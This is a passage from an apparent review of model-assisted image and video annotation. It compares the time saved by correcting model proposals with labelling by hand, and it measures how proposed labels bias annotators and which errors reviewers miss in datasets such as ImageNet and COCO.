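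The team also had a separate group of annotators check every masklet and send back for more work any that failed to follow the object correctly. For SAM 3, models took over part of this checking. The team labelled its validation and test videos with the Phase 1 method, so that SAM 2's proposals would not influence the labels used to score it.

The model improved as the team added data from each phase. With the number of training steps fixed, it scored 50.0 on the validation videos with existing datasets alone, 53.0 with Phase 1 data added, 58.8 with Phase 2 and 62.5 with Phase 3. The amount of data also grew with each phase, so these scores cannot show whether a label from Phase 3 helps the model as much as one from Phase 1.

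### Smaller loops, often with one annotator

Few projects have Meta's resources. In Cellpose 2.0, a user corrects one image, retrains the model in less than a minute and moves on to the next. Pachitariu and Stringer tested this with one annotator and five training images for each of two types of image. They counted the objects that the annotator had to draw by hand:

| Method | Breast tissue | Cultured cells |
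|---|---|---|
| Manual labelling | 663 | 897 |
| Loop with an untrained model | 370 | 528 |
| Loop with a pretrained model | 167 | 158 |

The loop alone reduced the drawing by a little over 40%. Starting from a model already trained on other cell images raised the reduction to 75% for tissue and 82% for cultured cells. Only the loop with a pretrained model came close to the best accuracy with so few drawn objects.

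As Sporring points out, these figures count objects, not time. The annotator also had to inspect the outlines that needed no drawing. Pachitariu and Stringer estimate that the whole process takes one to two hours per image type. The same person also labelled the test images, so the results show that the model learned one annotator's style, which was the aim, but they don't show that other annotators would save as much work.

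Smith and colleagues measured how long it took to correct predictions compared with outlining by hand. One physician outlined hearts in 933 CT scans with RootPainter3D, whose model started with random parameters and trained continuously as the physician made corrections. For comparison, the physician also outlined the first ten and last ten hearts by hand in standard clinical software. The last ten took an average of 122 seconds each with RootPainter3D and 421 seconds by hand, a saving of 71%. The physician had already seen those ten scans when outlining them by hand, which should have shortened the manual times if it had any effect.

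RootPainter3D was slower than manual work at first, and took about 110 scans to become faster. One reason is that the physician checked every slice when using RootPainter3D, but when working manually drew only every third slice and let the clinical software fill in the others. Sporring adds that the time for the last ten hearts excludes the effort spent on training the model earlier. The saving therefore matters to a hospital with hundreds more hearts to outline, but much less to one with fifty.

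Even after the model was well trained, two of its predictions in the last 600 scans had a Dice score below 0.9 with the corrected outline. In both scans, the patient had a large tumour next to the heart. An annotator who had stopped checking after hundreds of good predictions would have missed these errors. Many of the slowest edits, however, were small changes along the edge of the heart that would rarely have affected the radiation dose much.

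More recent studies, with similarly few annotators, also report large savings. In *XpertLoop* (Jaiswal and colleagues, 2026), radiologists corrected the predictions of fully trained models, with one radiologist for each timed task. According to Sporring's review, the largest saving was 90% for kidneys but 48% for tumours, which vary more from patient to patient. The estimated financial saving for tumours was $5.63 per scan, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of $7.26 to a gain of $26.09. In *SurgSLOT* (2025), one annotator labelled 200 instrument masks in surgical video both ways, making 3 a minute by hand and 26 with assistance.

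### When correcting is slower than drawing

Simple counting shows how good a set of proposals must be. Marchesoni-Acland and Facciolo (2023), in *IAdet*, model the work of labelling boxes for one class of object. Drawing a box takes two clicks, deleting one takes one click, and moving to the next image takes one key press. Let TP be the number of correct proposals, FP the number of wrong ones, and FN the number of objects without a correct proposal. The number of actions per image is then:

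manual labelling = 1 + 2 (TP + FN)

correcting = 1 + FP + 2 FN

Correcting predictions takes fewer actions than labelling by hand if more than a third of the proposals are correct (FP < 2 TP). Recall affects only how many actions are saved. In the earlier example of ten objects and eight proposals, six of them correct, correcting takes 1 + 2 + 8 = 11 actions, compared with 21 by hand.

If the proposals are too poor to correct, the annotator can delete them all with one key and start again, so assistance adds at most one action per image. The workload model leaves out the time needed to look at the proposals, which makes assistance seem better than it is.

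Marchesoni-Acland and Facciolo used this model to simulate an annotator who takes one action per second and makes no mistakes, while a detector trains in the background. Assistance saved an average of 25% of the annotator's time over 11 PASCAL classes, ranging from 13% for bottles to 40% for cats. The detector's proposals became useful only after the annotator had labelled more than 100 images, which is about a quarter of the sheep class (about 420 images).

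Further tests on the sheep images show how much the result depends on the detector and on the annotator's speed:

| Set-up | Change in annotation time |
|---|---|
| Standard detector (SSD), one action per second | 22% less |
| More accurate detector (Faster R-CNN) | 52% less |
| Annotator five times slower | 37% less |
| Annotator five times faster | 12% more |
| Detector not trained on other images first | 15% more |

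The fast annotator would have finished by hand in under nine minutes, so the detector had too little time to train. With the untrained detector, assistance added 390 actions over about 420 images, close to the maximum of one extra action per image. The tool always showed at least one box, however low the detector's confidence was. Showing no boxes until the detector had improved would have avoided most of those extra actions.

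The choice and order of images matter as well. In *Iterative Bounding Box Annotation for Object Detection*, Adhikari and Huttunen also simulated the annotator, and counted each added or deleted box as one correction. The table shows how far proposals reduced the number of boxes an annotator had to handle, compared with drawing them all:

| Images and detector | Random order | Most objects first | Original order |
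|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor video, Faster R-CNN | 76% | 57% | 36% |
| Indoor video, SSD | 47% | 32% | 19% |
| People in Open Images, Faster R-CNN | 46% | 60% | 46% |
| People in Open Images, SSD | 20% | 35% | 20% |
| PASCAL, 20 classes, Faster R-CNN | 18% | 21% | 25% |
| PASCAL, 20 classes, SSD | 3% | 6% | 8% |

The 76% reduction for indoor video is probably due largely to similar frames. Random order spreads neighbouring frames over different batches, so the detector has often trained on a near-copy of the frame it is labelling. For PASCAL, labelling one class at a time raised the average reduction from 25% to as much as 51%, but someone has to sort the images by class first.

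Neither simulation corrected boxes with an IoU of at least 0.5. Marchesoni-Acland and Facciolo say the greatest weakness of their evaluation is that it did not model the label noise from these boxes.

Tenckhoff and colleagues instead timed actual labelling of 200 crop images. Assistance reduced labelling time by up to 53.8%, with the largest reductions in the later batches. By the last batch, annotators had to draw hardly any boxes from scratch. The 53.8% is a maximum, not the saving over the whole job. The paper does not give the number of annotators.

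### Is repeated retraining worth it?

Good proposals save time whatever their source, so a loop that retrains the model after every batch should be compared with simpler ways of producing them. Adhikari and Huttunen made one such comparison on the indoor images. In earlier work, they had trained a detector once, on 5% to 10% of the images, and used it to propose boxes for the rest. This reduced the work by 79% to 81%, and retraining after every batch reduced it by 80%. The loop's main advantage was that nobody had to decide in advance how many images to label by hand.

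Labelling with a general-purpose model can be faster than correcting a specialised model that is repeatedly retrained. Sporring reviews an experiment by Dendukuri and colleagues (2026) in which two trained annotators labelled surgical videos. Labelling took 6.34 minutes per video by hand, 3.56 minutes when annotators corrected the retrained model's proposals, and 1.60 minutes with SAM 2, a general-purpose model. The methods gave annotators different tools, so the times do not isolate the effect of retraining, but they suggest that a project should try an existing model before building its own retraining loop.

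If the goal is a good model rather than a finished set of labels, the fairest test gives each method the same amount of human time. The developers of the original RootPainter, which works on two-dimensional images, ran such a test on three sets of plant images. Two of them spent equal time correcting a model's predictions and labelling images fully by hand. They then compared the resulting models' measurements with reference measurements. The average R², a measure of agreement for which 1 is perfect, was 0.80 after correction and 0.75 after manual labelling, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both people also always did the corrections first. Sporring concludes that the test shows neither that correction is better nor that the two methods are equally good.

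## How far does a proposed label sway the annotator?

A proposed label can sway annotators strongly or have no detectable effect, depending on the images and the classes. In two studies that compared votes with and without a proposal, proposing a class changed its share of the votes by between −2 and +17 percentage points. This proposal bias is also called the default effect, anchoring or confirmation bias.

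To measure how far proposed labels sway annotators, researchers need to compare what annotators choose with and without a proposal. The acceptance rate alone is not enough, because annotators would have chosen many of the proposed labels anyway.

### The same images with and without a proposal

*Label Smarter, Not Harder* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison for four image collections: CIFAR-10 (tiny photographs of animals and vehicles), turkeys with and without injuries, mouse bone, and plankton. The table shows how often annotators chose the class the model proposed.

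| Images | Without the proposal | With the proposal | Rise | Rise as a share of votes for other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 78.6% | 4.9 points | 19% |
| Turkeys | 73.3% | 78.0% | 4.8 points | 18% |
| Mouse bone | 73.2% | 85.0% | 11.8 points | 44% |
| Plankton | 86.2% | 91.9% | 5.7 points | 41% |

The last column gives the rise in votes for the proposed class as a share of the votes that went to other classes without a proposal. For plankton, about 14 in every 100 votes went to other classes without a proposal, and showing the proposal moved nearly 6 of them to the proposed class. The rise was similar for CIFAR-10, but there were 26 such votes, so the share that moved was less than half as large.

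The votes with proposals came from a small experiment in *A data-centric approach for improving ambiguous labels* (2021). For each collection, three people from a pool of six experts and hired workers labelled the images three times under each condition. With class proposals, one plankton annotator finished in 13 minutes instead of 51. Agreement between that person's rounds rose from 0.73 to 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance. The higher agreement is weak evidence of better labels, because the same proposal can lead an annotator to make the same mistake every time.

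The averages combine right and wrong proposals, so they do not show whether the extra votes improved the labels. A pull towards the right label can prevent mistakes. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 high-school students judge 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, with and without help from a deliberately imperfect classifier. The students' accuracy, measured against the labels in a public repository, rose from 60.4% to 65.3% with assistance. An independent panel of radiologists gave a definite verdict on only 27 of the images. Accuracy against those verdicts rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that could be due to chance.

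### A formula for acceptance

In the four collections, acceptance rose almost in a straight line with the share of people who would have picked the class unprompted. Schmarje and colleagues describe the relationship with a formula:

A = d + (u − d) × p

Here p is the share of annotators who would choose the class with no proposal, and A is the share who choose it when the model proposes it. The offset d is the acceptance rate for a class that nobody would have chosen, so a larger d means a stronger bias. The upper bound u is the acceptance rate for a class that everybody would have chosen. The researchers set it at 0.99 because a few annotators will reject even an obvious label by mistake or out of preference. Annotators who reject the proposal choose among the other classes in their usual proportions.

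For mouse bone, d was 0.36. If 40% of annotators would choose a class unprompted, proposing it gives A = 0.36 + 0.63 × 0.40 = 0.61, so a minority choice becomes the majority choice. A proposed class wins a majority once p, the share who would choose it unprompted, exceeds (0.50 − 0.36) / 0.63 = 0.22, so it can win even if more than three in four annotators would have chosen something else.

*Annotating Ambiguous Images* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) added a fifth collection, of 3,761 vertebrae that non-medical annotators graded for fractures. It is by far the largest of these tests, with about 250,000 annotations.

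| Images | Offset d | Speed-up from proposals |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.10 | 2.5 times |
| Vertebrae | 0.11 | 1.2 times |
| Turkeys | 0.22 | 1.5 times |
| Mouse bone | 0.36 | 1.4 times |
| Plankton | 0.58 | 4.4 times |

Plankton had the strongest bias and the largest speed-up, but the two do not always go together. Proposals made CIFAR-10 labelling 2.5 times faster with the smallest offset of all the datasets. The researchers link the small speed-up for the vertebrae to the class balance, since 90% of the images belonged to one class and a proposal therefore gave little extra information.

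The formula fits reasonably well. When Schmarje and colleagues used it to simulate annotators, the mismatch with the real annotators' choices was 2.0% to 4.8%, compared with 5.0% to 10.6% for a simulation that ignored the proposals. However, the improvement was small for turkeys, and the published offsets do not always reproduce the averages in the first table. The formula gives 78.3% for turkeys, close to the measured 78.0%, but the 75.6% it gives for CIFAR-10 accounts for less than half of the rise to 78.6%.

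A good fit also doesn't show why annotators accept proposals. If u is 1, the formula becomes A = d + (1 − d) × p, which describes annotators who accept a share d of the proposals without looking and judge the rest as usual. The same formula can be written as A = p + d × (1 − p), which describes annotators who look at every image, with the proposal persuading a share d of those who would have disagreed. Carelessness and persuasion can therefore produce the same acceptance rate, so counting acceptances cannot distinguish them.

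### Estimating the unprompted vote

If d is known, the formula can be turned round to estimate what people would have chosen without the proposal:

p = (A − d) / (u − d)

Suppose 7 of 11 annotators accept a mouse-bone proposal, 3 choose a second class and 1 chooses a third. The acceptance rate is 0.64, so the estimate of p is (0.64 − 0.36) / 0.63 = 0.44. The method divides the remaining 0.56 between the other classes in the ratio 3 to 1, giving 0.42 and 0.14. The proposed class led the second by 7 votes to 3, but their estimated probabilities are nearly equal. The result is a *soft label*, which gives a probability for each class instead of a single answer.

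The correction is noisy when there are few votes. With 11 votes, changing one vote moves the estimate of p from 0.44 to 0.29 or 0.58. With three votes, the only possible estimates after clipping to the range 0 to 1 are 0 (for zero or one acceptance), 0.49 and 1. The correction divides chance differences by u − d, which magnifies them, so it is noisiest where the bias is strongest.

CleverLabel, the full method in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, therefore adds a second step called blending, which mixes the votes with the typical confusions for the leading class, such as how often people mistake a truck for a car. The researchers tested the combination on simulated votes. The table gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the resulting soft labels and the true ones, which is 0 when the two are identical.

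| Votes per image | Blending only | Blending and correction, d = 0.1 | Blending and correction, estimated d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Correcting with each dataset's estimated offset made the labels worse with three votes and began to help at about 20, more than most projects can afford. The simulated votes followed the same formula that the correction reverses, so the test shows how well the method works if that formula is right.

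On the real votes, CleverLabel removed 65% of the average bias for turkeys, 46% for CIFAR-10, 23% for mouse bone and 20% for plankton. It used an offset of 0.1 throughout because people running a project will rarely know the true value. That cautious setting probably explains why it removed the smallest share of the bias in the two collections with the largest offsets.

Estimating d is difficult. For the benchmark, Schmarje and colleagues had one author judge 20 images per dataset with proposals that only 20% to 40% of people would have chosen. The estimates were consistently too low, perhaps because the author knew how unpopular the proposals were. The team therefore multiplied the estimates by 1.3.

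No correction of this kind can fix a unanimous mistake. If all 11 annotators accept a wrong proposal, the estimate of p is 1, the same as for an obviously correct label.

### Strong for some classes, weak or absent for others

The bias can vary as much within a dataset as between datasets. In 2026, Penquitt and colleagues relabelled four detection datasets, mainly to find missed objects, and also tested their own procedure for proposal bias. In the normal procedure, one person marked an object as, for example, a cup. Later annotators saw a box around it, with "cup" as the first option, and either confirmed that class or picked another. For the test, 11 annotators worked without a proposal and classified 1,000 objects from each dataset, or from each broad group of COCO classes.

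| Objects | Proposed class chosen without the proposal | With the proposal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO kitchenware | 73.4% | 90.2% | +16.8 points |
| COCO accessories | 77.2% | 91.4% | +14.2 points |
| COCO sports equipment | 82.3% | 92.8% | +10.5 points |
| PASCAL VOC | 84.5% | 91.5% | +7.0 points |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 82.7% | 88.8% | +6.1 points |
| COCO animals | 78.4% | 82.9% | +4.5 points |
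| COCO vehicles | 81.0% | 84.2% | +3.2 points |
| COCO people | 88.3% | 87.6% | −0.7 points |
| KITTI (street scenes) | 88.6% | 86.8% | −1.8 points |

Penquitt and colleagues attribute the variation to how ambiguous the objects are and how distinct the classes look. That fits kitchenware, where a cup can resemble a bowl, but ambiguity cannot explain all of it. Annotators who saw no proposal chose the class it would have suggested about equally often for accessories and animals, yet showing the proposal had three times as much effect on accessories.

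The proposals in this test came from people, so a person's label can also influence the next annotator. Proposal bias is therefore broader than *automation bias*, which is over-reliance on the output of an automated system.

The two versions also differed in more than the proposal. In the version without proposals, the researchers shuffled objects of all classes together to keep annotators from getting into the habit of giving the same answer. Each answer took about twice as long there. Part of the difference in the table may come from that habit or from working faster, rather than from the proposed label.

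To reduce the bias, the team tried CleverLabel with many settings and a simpler method that multiplies the proposed class's share by a fixed factor, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. With a factor of 0.5, a proposed class with 10 of 11 votes drops from 0.91 to 0.83. The simpler method worked best for several groups. It cut the average bias from 7.0 to 3.2 points on PASCAL VOC and, with a factor of 0.3, from 16.8 to 7.2 points for kitchenware.

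Individual labels improved much less than the averages. The average distance between an object's soft label and the one annotators produced without a proposal fell by 7% on PASCAL VOC and 9% for kitchenware. Lowering the proposed class's probability on every object can correct the average without identifying the objects on which the proposal changed annotators' minds.

### Extra work, first impressions and attitudes to AI

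The paired tests measure the size of the bias but give little evidence about its causes. In the largest experiment on those causes, *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,784 crowd workers to different working conditions. The workers checked figures from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, so the results may not fully apply to images.

Each participant saw ten tables, each with a value that the instructions attributed to AI. The researchers had in fact chosen the values themselves, which let them control the errors. They varied three things:

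- whether a participant who rejected a value had to type in the right one
- whether the first three values were all right or all wrong
- whether the most accurate 10% of participants would earn a bonus.

They then scored the other seven tables, of which four had a wrong value and three a right one.

Participants who had to type a correction rejected fewer values. They accepted more wrong values but also rejected fewer right ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Raw accuracy was slightly higher when corrections were compulsory, at 68% against 66%, but there was no difference in a regression that adjusted for participants' characteristics.

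Overall accuracy can therefore hide this effect, probably more so in practice than in the experiment, where more than half of the scored values were wrong. If nine in ten proposals are right, a general reluctance to reject mostly prevents false rejections, so accuracy can rise even as annotators accept more of the model's errors.

The accuracy of the first three values made no meaningful difference to how participants treated the rest. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either arrived with firm beliefs about AI or judged each table separately. A third possibility is that many participants did not notice the early errors and so had no reason to lose trust. The bonus made no meaningful difference either, though £0.75 for the top tenth was a weak incentive.

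Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 of the participants had completed a survey of these attitudes at least a week earlier. Those with a more favourable view accepted more wrong values and were less accurate, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

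The kind of error affected how often participants caught it more than any of the conditions did. They caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of values from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that broke a rule in the instructions. Participants probably accepted many of these last errors through a lack of understanding rather than deference to the AI. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, because no group read the tables without a suggestion.

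Expertise might also protect against the bias. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowd workers anchored on a language model's suggestions when labelling text, but leaves open whether specialists would anchor less.

### Why heavy editing does not rule out bias

In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026) recorded every edit that 18 volunteers made while labelling ambiguous surveillance-style videos. The volunteers marked where each event began and ended, named it and judged whether it was normal or abnormal. Each person labelled five videos from scratch and five with a model's suggested segments and labels, for a total of 180 sessions.

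Assistance cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds. The volunteers accepted only 24% of the suggested segments unchanged, so they were not simply clicking through. They moved the boundaries of 65%, changed the labels of 50%, and split or merged 57%, often making several kinds of edit to the same segment.

The annotators deleted none of the suggested segments, and on average they moved the start of a segment by only 1.4 seconds and the end by 1.1 seconds. Gutiérrez and colleagues point out that people may adjust what the model proposes instead of dividing the video themselves. An edit shows that the annotator disagreed with some detail, but not how they would have divided the video without suggestions.

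Comparing the two conditions gives better evidence:

| Measure | From scratch | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators (1 is perfect) | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Spread of start times | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread of end times | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variety of event labels (entropy) | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Variety of normal/abnormal judgements (entropy) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

People who saw suggestions agreed more on when an event began and ended, while the variety of their labels hardly changed. The researchers conclude that the suggestions mainly influenced timing, but caution that 18 people are too few to rule out subtler effects on meaning. Stable variety also does not rule out a shift in which labels people chose. If the suggestions moved half the votes from "fight" to "robbery" in one video and did the reverse in another, the average variety could stay the same.

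The labelled segments also formed neater groups when measured with CLIP, an image-and-text model of the same family as the one that made the suggestions. The score for this grouping rose from 0.28 to 0.41, with an increase in 25 of the 30 videos. Cleaner boundaries would raise the score, but so would a shift towards the model's way of dividing up the video. The study cannot show which of these happened, because there is no independent reference for these ambiguous scenes.

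### Inattention, saved effort or reasonable trust?

Annotators may accept a proposed label because the model is usually right, which can be a good reason. They may also accept it without good reason, because they didn't look properly or because rejecting it takes more work.

Suppose an annotator thinks an object is 60% likely to be a bowl and 40% likely to be a cup, and a classifier that chooses correctly between the two 80% of the time predicts "cup". If the classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the annotator's, the odds in favour of a cup become (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 2.67, or a probability of 73%, so the annotator should switch to "cup". If the classifier were right only 55% of the time, the probability would be 45%, and the annotator should stay with "bowl".

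Even reasonable trust can distort a soft label, though. If 11 annotators all reason this way, they may vote unanimously for "cup" although each is only 73% sure. The same classifier prediction has influenced all 11 votes, so their agreement overstates the evidence. Such trust may help when a project needs only the best answer for each image, but it does harm when the labels are meant to record human uncertainty.

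Experiments can separate the three explanations by changing one thing at a time:

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Mix in proposals that nobody would choose unprompted | Annotators accept some of them |
| Saved effort | Make rejection easier or harder, with the same proposals | Acceptance rises when rejection takes more work |
| Reasonable trust | Change how accurate the proposals are, and tell annotators | Annotators follow accurate proposals more closely |

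There is little evidence on inattention. Schmarje and colleagues showed an annotator only proposals that nobody would have chosen. Their formula predicts that the annotator would accept a share d of these, which is 36% for mouse bone, but the annotator accepted none except on the plankton images. The annotator knew about the effect, and a long run of absurd proposals would make anyone more careful, so a fair test needs to mix a few bad proposals in with good ones. The result does suggest that d depends partly on what other proposals the annotator sees, and is not a fixed property of the images.

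Response times are a poor substitute for such a test. Quick acceptance may mean the annotator did not look, or that the label was easy to confirm. In *Bias in the Loop*, participants spent 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 seconds on right ones.

The evidence that annotators accept labels to save effort is stronger, because Beck and colleagues assigned the extra typing at random and kept the suggestions the same. The effect was modest, but the task had only ten tables, and typing corrections may become more tiresome over a full day. Many image-labelling tools similarly require one click to accept a class but a search through a list to replace it.

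Researchers can measure trust by asking for an answer before and after showing the proposal. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, uses this design with numerical estimates. When the AI's figure was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, participants gave the AI's figure a weight of 0.74 and their first estimate 0.26 in their final answer. When the AI's figure was further from the truth, the weights were 0.30 and 0.64. According to the fitted equation, a participant who first said 20 and then saw a worse suggestion of 40 would end up at about 27.

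Participants therefore relied less on bad advice but did not ignore it. Some of the difference between the weights may be a statistical artefact, because in many of the cases where the AI did better, the participant's first estimate was unusually poor. A second attempt would probably have improved on it even without advice. Researchers could measure that improvement with a control group that makes two estimates without seeing the AI's figure.

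Asking for an answer first also changes the task, since people may defend what they have already said. A cleaner design randomly assigns each image a right proposal, a plausible wrong one or none. Comparing answers given after wrong proposals with answers given without one shows how many errors the proposals cause, and the same comparison for right proposals shows how many they prevent. Varying the effort needed to reject a proposal and the stated accuracy of the model in the same experiment would help to show why proposals sway annotators.

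## Which mistakes do annotators miss when they only review proposals?

Annotators who only review proposals tend to miss two kinds of mistake. If they see one label at a time, they often accept it even though another class would fit better, because nothing on the screen reminds them of the other class. If they see a set of boxes, they can check every box and still overlook an object that has no box. The best evidence on the first problem comes from ImageNet, and on the second from object detection datasets such as COCO.

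### How annotators checked ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, long used to compare image classifiers. Its proposals came from image search, not from a trained model. The creators entered the name of a class, such as "whippet", into several search engines and used it as the proposed label for every image returned. Crowd workers then saw a grid of these images with a description of the class, and were asked to pick the ones that contained such an object and ignore other objects. An image entered the dataset if a convincing majority picked it.

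ImageNet's crowd workers judged each label in isolation, without knowing what the other 999 classes were. This kind of review catches most obvious errors but misses many plausible ones, such as confusions among ImageNet's 24 breeds of terrier, which few crowd workers can tell apart. Suppose 1,000 images are retrieved for one breed of dog, but 100 of them show a similar breed. If workers accept 95% of the right images and 80% of the lookalikes, 855 right images and 80 wrong ones pass, and the error rate falls only from 10% to 8.6%. If the wrong images had shown cars and workers had accepted 2% of them, the error rate would have fallen to 0.2%.

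Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020), in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, compared two ways of asking workers about the same images. They took 10,000 images, ten from each class, and combined each image's original label with the top five predictions from each of ten models, which gave about 14 possible labels per image. In the validate task, nine workers judged each label on its own, as in the original procedure. In the classify task, which covered the 6,761 images for which another label seemed possible, nine workers saw the most plausible labels together, chose one for each distinct object and marked the main object.

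For nearly 40% of the images, workers in the validate task accepted another label at least as often as the ImageNet label. Even when an image had only one object, they often accepted as many as ten classes. Workers who saw the labels side by side chose far fewer for the main object.

The 40% is not an error rate, because some of these images contain several objects and two labels can both be right. A search engine may also have found the right breed even if the workers could not confirm it. The original labels had already passed one vote, some of them by luck, so they would tend to get less support in a second. Tsipras and colleagues repeated the analysis with five workers per label instead of nine, which should have made this effect larger, but the results barely changed.

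More than a fifth of the images (2,156) contained objects from at least two classes. In 650 of them, most workers chose something other than the ImageNet label as the main object. For example, an image labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) may mainly show a military uniform. A reviewer asked only "Does this contain a pickelhaube?" would correctly say yes. The search query determined which of the correct labels the image received, and no annotator had a chance to choose between them.

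No reviewer could have caught some of the errors, because the class list had overlapping classes, such as "maillot" and "maillot, tank suit". For several confusing pairs of classes, no model in the study did much better than chance at telling the two apart, probably because the image searches had mixed them and the workers could not separate them.

### Showing several labels at once

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the 50,000 validation images by showing workers up to eight labels together. To choose the proposals, they collected predictions from 19 models and had five experts label 256 images. They then found a group of six models that still proposed nearly all the right labels (97.1% recall) and reduced the average number of proposals per image from 13 to 7.4.

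Only 28.3% of the proposals were right, so workers had to reject most of them. That probably discourages them from accepting proposals out of habit. Seeing the labels together also lets them compare, which showed that an image labelled "quill" was of a feather boa and one labelled "passenger car" was of a school bus. For 90% of the images that kept any label, the new labels included the original one. About 29% of the relabelled images had several objects or a class that appears in the list under two names, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

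The 97.1% is somewhat inflated because the experts chose from the labels that the 19 models had proposed, so a correct label that no model suggested did not count as missing. Workers also left out many labels that they did see. A simple majority vote kept only 71.8% of the labels that the experts accepted, perhaps because the instructions told workers to say yes only if they were 95% sure. The team got better results by weighting each worker's answers by that worker's estimated error rate.

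Beyer and colleagues kept the original ImageNet label without review if all the models agreed with it, so workers never saw about half of the images. This saved a lot of work, but most image classifiers are trained on ImageNet's own labels, so they may repeat its mistakes.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), an automatic filter flagged 11% of the ImageNet images as suspicious. Experts found errors in 41% of the flagged images they checked and in 16% of the unflagged ones. If those rates hold for the whole set, flagged errors make up 4.6% of all images and unflagged errors 14%, so the filter missed about three-quarters of the errors. However, more than half of the unflagged errors were images with several correct labels, not images with a plainly wrong label.

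For the most recent full relabelling, described in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) used seven trained annotators instead of crowd workers. The annotators studied the images and definitions for each group of related classes before working through it. They found that about 12% of the original validation labels were wrong, 33.3% of the images needed several labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

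The annotators also saw up to five proposed boxes and a classifier's 20 best guesses, with example pictures, to help them notice objects they might overlook. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that these predictions may have influenced the annotators' decisions. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) also reports that, in a relabelling of 625 ImageNet classes, the list of 20 predictions could introduce bias but prevented many omissions. A longer list is more likely to include the right label, but it doesn't help when the model ranks that label too low to make the list.

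### How many missed objects does a reviewer add?

For boxes and masks, the recall of the finished labels depends on both the model and the reviewer. Let r be the model's recall, and h the chance that a reviewer adds an object the model missed. If the reviewer keeps every right proposal, the recall of the finished labels is:

R = r + (1 − r) × h

Suppose the images contain 1,000 objects and the model proposes 800 of them (r = 0.80). If the reviewer adds 30% of the 200 objects the model missed (h = 0.30), that is 60 more, and 140 stay unlabelled. The share of objects labelled is then R = 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.86. If the tool only lets people accept or reject proposals, they can't add missed objects, so h is 0 and R equals r.

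Suppose the same person, labelling by hand, would find a share m of the objects. Assistance then raises recall only if

h > (m − r) / (1 − r)

For m = 0.87 and r = 0.80, assistance raises recall only if h exceeds 0.35. Assistance could never lower recall if h were equal to m, but h is probably lower. The objects that a model misses are often hard for people to see as well, and reviewers may search less carefully when an image already has plausible boxes.

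An experiment in *Are fast labeling methods reliable?* (Marzahl, Bertram and colleagues, 2020) separates the two reasons. Ten pathology experts first labelled cells in microscope images by hand. At least two weeks later, they corrected a set of existing labels for the same images. The experts thought a computer had produced these labels, and didn't know that the researchers had deleted some correct ones and added some wrong ones.

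| Deleted objects | Found by hand | Restored during review |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cells of clearly different types | 84% | 78% |
| Lung cells graded by iron content | 28% | 10% |
| Dividing tumour cells, easy to spot | 66% | 41% |
| Dividing tumour cells, medium | 43% | 26% |
| Dividing tumour cells, hard to spot | 26% | 18% |

The middle column shows how hard the objects were to find, and the drop between it and the last column shows the effect of reviewing. In every row, experts found fewer of the deleted cells when reviewing, even though they had seen the images before. The first row is weak evidence because it covers only five deleted cells. The last row is probably the closest to normal practice, because the researchers graded difficulty by a model's scores, and a real detector would tend to miss the cells with low scores.

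The researchers deleted 20% of the dividing cells, so r was 0.80. The experts restored about 28% of them on average, which gives a recall of about 0.86 if they kept all the correct labels. That is still far better than working by hand, since the experts had found only about 45% of the same deleted cells unaided. Overall accuracy on this task rose from 0.43 to 0.70. But the experiment favoured assistance, because the proposals were the reference labels with some errors added, and few detectors are that accurate.

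The experts were even worse at removing false labels. When they checked each proposal, they left 71% to 84% of the fake dividing cells in place, with the highest figure for the most convincing fakes. When they worked by hand, they marked only 14% to 26% of the same cells as dividing.

### Hand-made datasets miss objects too

Annotators also miss objects when they label by hand. People drew the original labels in COCO, KITTI, Cityscapes and Pascal VOC largely by hand, and all four datasets lack labels for many visible objects. For their 2026 relabelling, Penquitt and colleagues had experts search 600 images from each dataset (500 for Cityscapes) for objects without a label. The table gives the share of visible objects that the original labels missed.

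| Dataset | Original labels | New labels | New labels plus restored originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% | 3.6% |
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% | 10.6% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% |

The new labels came from a much more thorough search. For each class, three annotators in turn looked through every image and marked any object that still lacked a point. The second and third could see the earlier points, so they too were reviewing an incomplete set. All three still missed some objects that the original annotators had found. Experts judged 2,037 of the 3,057 COCO boxes that appeared only in the original labels to be valid. The last column of the table shows the miss rates after the team added most of these objects back.

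Miss rates can be low on narrower tasks. In an earlier relabelling of KITTI that covered only pedestrians, Penquitt and colleagues found 2 missed pedestrians out of 379 when experts audited 200 images.

### Are missed objects the most common error?

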